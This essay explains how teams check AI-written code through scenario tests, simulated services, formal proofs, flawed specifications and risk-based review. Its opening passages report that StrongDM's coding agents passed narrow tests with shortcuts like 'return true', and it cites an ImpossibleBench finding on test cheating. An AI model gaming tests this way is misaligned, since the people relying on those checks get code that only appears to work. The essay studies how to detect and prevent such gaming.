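StrongDM calls its method a software factory. The programmer Simon Willison visited its three-person AI team in October 2025 and described its work the following February (Willison, *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, 2026). People design the specifications and choose the situations that the software must handle. No person reads the code, which agents write, test and correct until the results are good enough.

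*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team that did not get far until it added tests. Its agents then learned to pass narrow tests with shortcuts such as `return true`. The team responded by writing scenarios, which each describe a user's task from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. A language model judges the results. The team's main measure, "satisfaction", is the share of all runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

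StrongDM's software manages people's permissions across other companies' services, so StrongDM's agents used public documentation to build imitations of six of those services, including Slack and Google Drive. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on the imitations without reaching usage limits or endangering real accounts.

Other research supports parts of this design. Hiding tests from agents nearly eliminated cheating in ImpossibleBench, and a scenario that runs the whole program can expose functions that do not work together. But a high satisfaction rate can conceal a serious failure. If 9,990 of 10,000 runs go well, satisfaction is 99.9% whether the other ten produce a clumsy message or leave former employees with access to confidential files.

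The imitations can also differ from the real services. Suppose a real service lists a person's groups 100 at a time, while the imitation returns the full list at once. A program that requests the list once and removes a departing employee from every group on it would pass all its scenarios. With the real service, an employee who belonged to 130 groups would remain in 30 of them.

Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, aimed to make them fully compatible with the most popular public software for connecting to each service. This should reveal many differences, but perhaps not the one in this example, because software that can request a second list also works when there is only one.

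Willison was impressed by the method but surprised to see a company use unreviewed code for security software. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises the same concern. Willison also questioned the cost. StrongDM recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI, or about $20,000 a month, which could exceed the cost of having people review the code. To show that its scenarios can replace review, StrongDM would need to publish how many serious faults reach its customers, preferably with the same figure for a comparable team that reviews its code.

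### What a proof covers

Formal verification involves a specification, the code and a checker. In the Dafny language, the specification for a sorting function could look like this:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

The first `ensures` line requires the output, `b`, to be in ascending order. The sorting code would follow, and Dafny would check that it meets the specification for every possible list. As in random testing, checking the order alone is not enough, because code that always returned an empty list would pass.

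The second line rules this out by requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. If it compared sets instead, which ignore repeats, the code could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] and still pass.

The complete specification doesn't require any particular speed, so a slow bubble sort would satisfy it. The specification would also be wrong for the games website, which lists scores from highest to lowest.

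Proofs are especially good at catching functions that do not fit together. Suppose the website's search function formally required an ascending list, while the sorting function guaranteed a descending one. Even if nobody thought to test a search for 9, the checker would reject the program because it could not prove that the search always receives an ascending list.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Nonsense in a model's proof does no harm, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program, so people can examine it far more thoroughly than the code it checks.

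### Proofs for real software

Proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

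The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. For each library, OSS-Fuzz has one or more small test programs, or entry points, that pass an input to some of the library's functions. The new proofs cover 239 of these entry points, about two per library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

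Each proof shows that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip.

Testing cannot establish that a program is correct for every possible input. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs, and a computer that tried a million per second would need about 38 billion years to try them all.

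But the proof does not show that the library gives the right answers. For example, an image-reading library that turned every file into a blank picture could satisfy the proof. The proof also does not cover functions that the test program never uses, or the library compiled for another type of chip. A reviewer could stop looking for crashes in the code the proof covers, but would still have to check that the pictures are right.

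Google DeepMind has proved more demanding properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for it. One of the proved properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read older messages. The proofs are about the machine code that the chip runs, so they do not depend on a model's description of what the program does.

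The checker verifies those 6.5 million lines, so experts do not have to read them. Experts still have to trust about 26,000 lines that state what the proofs should show and how the chip behaves, which one person could read in about 130 hours at 200 lines an hour. This is the strongest support for selective review, because people helped write the specifications while agents found the proofs alone.

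### When the specification is wrong

As proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain two ways a valid proof can mislead. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells verification services and benefits if customers think AI needs expert help, but their examples are persuasive.

A formal proof may be about the wrong program. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a data store, keeps its copies consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the one in the appendix of the well-known paper that Etcd's method comes from. Claude's version passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same series of tests, leading models' descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real code.

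The specification may also differ from what people meant. In another test, a model had to translate into formal language the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The model's version required x to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number makes 3ˣ equal 5, so the condition can never hold and any conclusion follows from it. A checker would therefore accept a proof of the model's version, even though the original statement is false.

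Such failures are common enough to matter. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Although 89.5% of its translations compiled, only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In CodeWalk, too, every ten-function program by GPT-5.6 Sol that the checker accepted had left out required parts of the specification.

AI reviewers do not fully solve this problem. Tolmach and Klaus report that, in one study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that models wrote for Rust programs. People may not do much better. Programmers in the earlier experiment recognised only 49% of incorrect assertions, which are small specifications.

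A reviewer can test a specification by checking whether it accepts programs that are obviously wrong. If a specification for sorting accepts code that always returns an empty list, it is missing a requirement. The reviewer doesn't need to understand the proof, but does have to think of wrong programs that would expose the gaps.

### Dividing the work

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of developers agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as a change's design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. Some interviewees said AI made this possible by clearing up minor faults first. Others no longer had time to read everything closely.

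JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) proposes dividing reviewers' attention by risk. When people review a colleague's code, they usually know that person's strengths and can ask about anything odd. A model presents every line with the same apparent confidence, so a reviewer cannot tell which lines deserve the most attention.

The framework has three levels. A reviewer starts with an overview of the whole change, then examines individual files, and finally reads particular pieces of code, guided by risk ratings for files and lines. If an agent changed ten files to add a refund button, the reviewer might study the code that calculates the refund and skim the code that sets the button's colour.

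Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) developed the framework in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* with help from 17 software professionals in workshops. They then showed an animated prototype to workshop participants and other professionals and asked for their opinions. The researchers discarded 54 of the 97 responses because AI appeared to have written them. Of the remaining 43 respondents, 35% had taken part in an earlier workshop, and 63% expected the tool to reduce their total effort. None had used it to review real code, so the survey does not show whether it would save time or catch more bugs.

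This approach depends heavily on accurate risk ratings. The faulty scheduling program is short, tidy and not obviously connected to anything sensitive, so a tool might well rate it as low risk. Newman and colleagues also warn that directing reviewers' attention can make them worse at finding defects on their own.

Their survey suggests moving more of the review work to the author of a code change. Among changes to team practices, developers most often named self-review before submission as one of the two most helpful. An author could run an AI reviewer, fix the clear mistakes and explain the purpose of the code change before a colleague reviews it. The study did not measure whether this improves the code.

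People still have to decide what the program should do, no matter how a team divides the work. In software that manages employees' access, for example, someone must choose whether employees lose their accounts when they give notice or on their last day. StrongDM's engineers never look at the code, but they make choices like this when they write specifications and scenarios.

They must also check that the specification expresses the choice. Suppose it requires only that nobody has access after their last day. A program that immediately locked out everyone, including current staff, would satisfy it. The specification must also require that current employees keep the access they need. Someone who knows the business might notice the omission sooner than an expert in proofs.

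Someone also has to be accountable for the result. One engineer told Newman and colleagues that some authors now pass reviewers' comments to an agent, which leaves only the reviewer responsible for the code. In the survey, 49% of developers said authors were unable to explain or justify a change more often than before AI, while 26% said less often.
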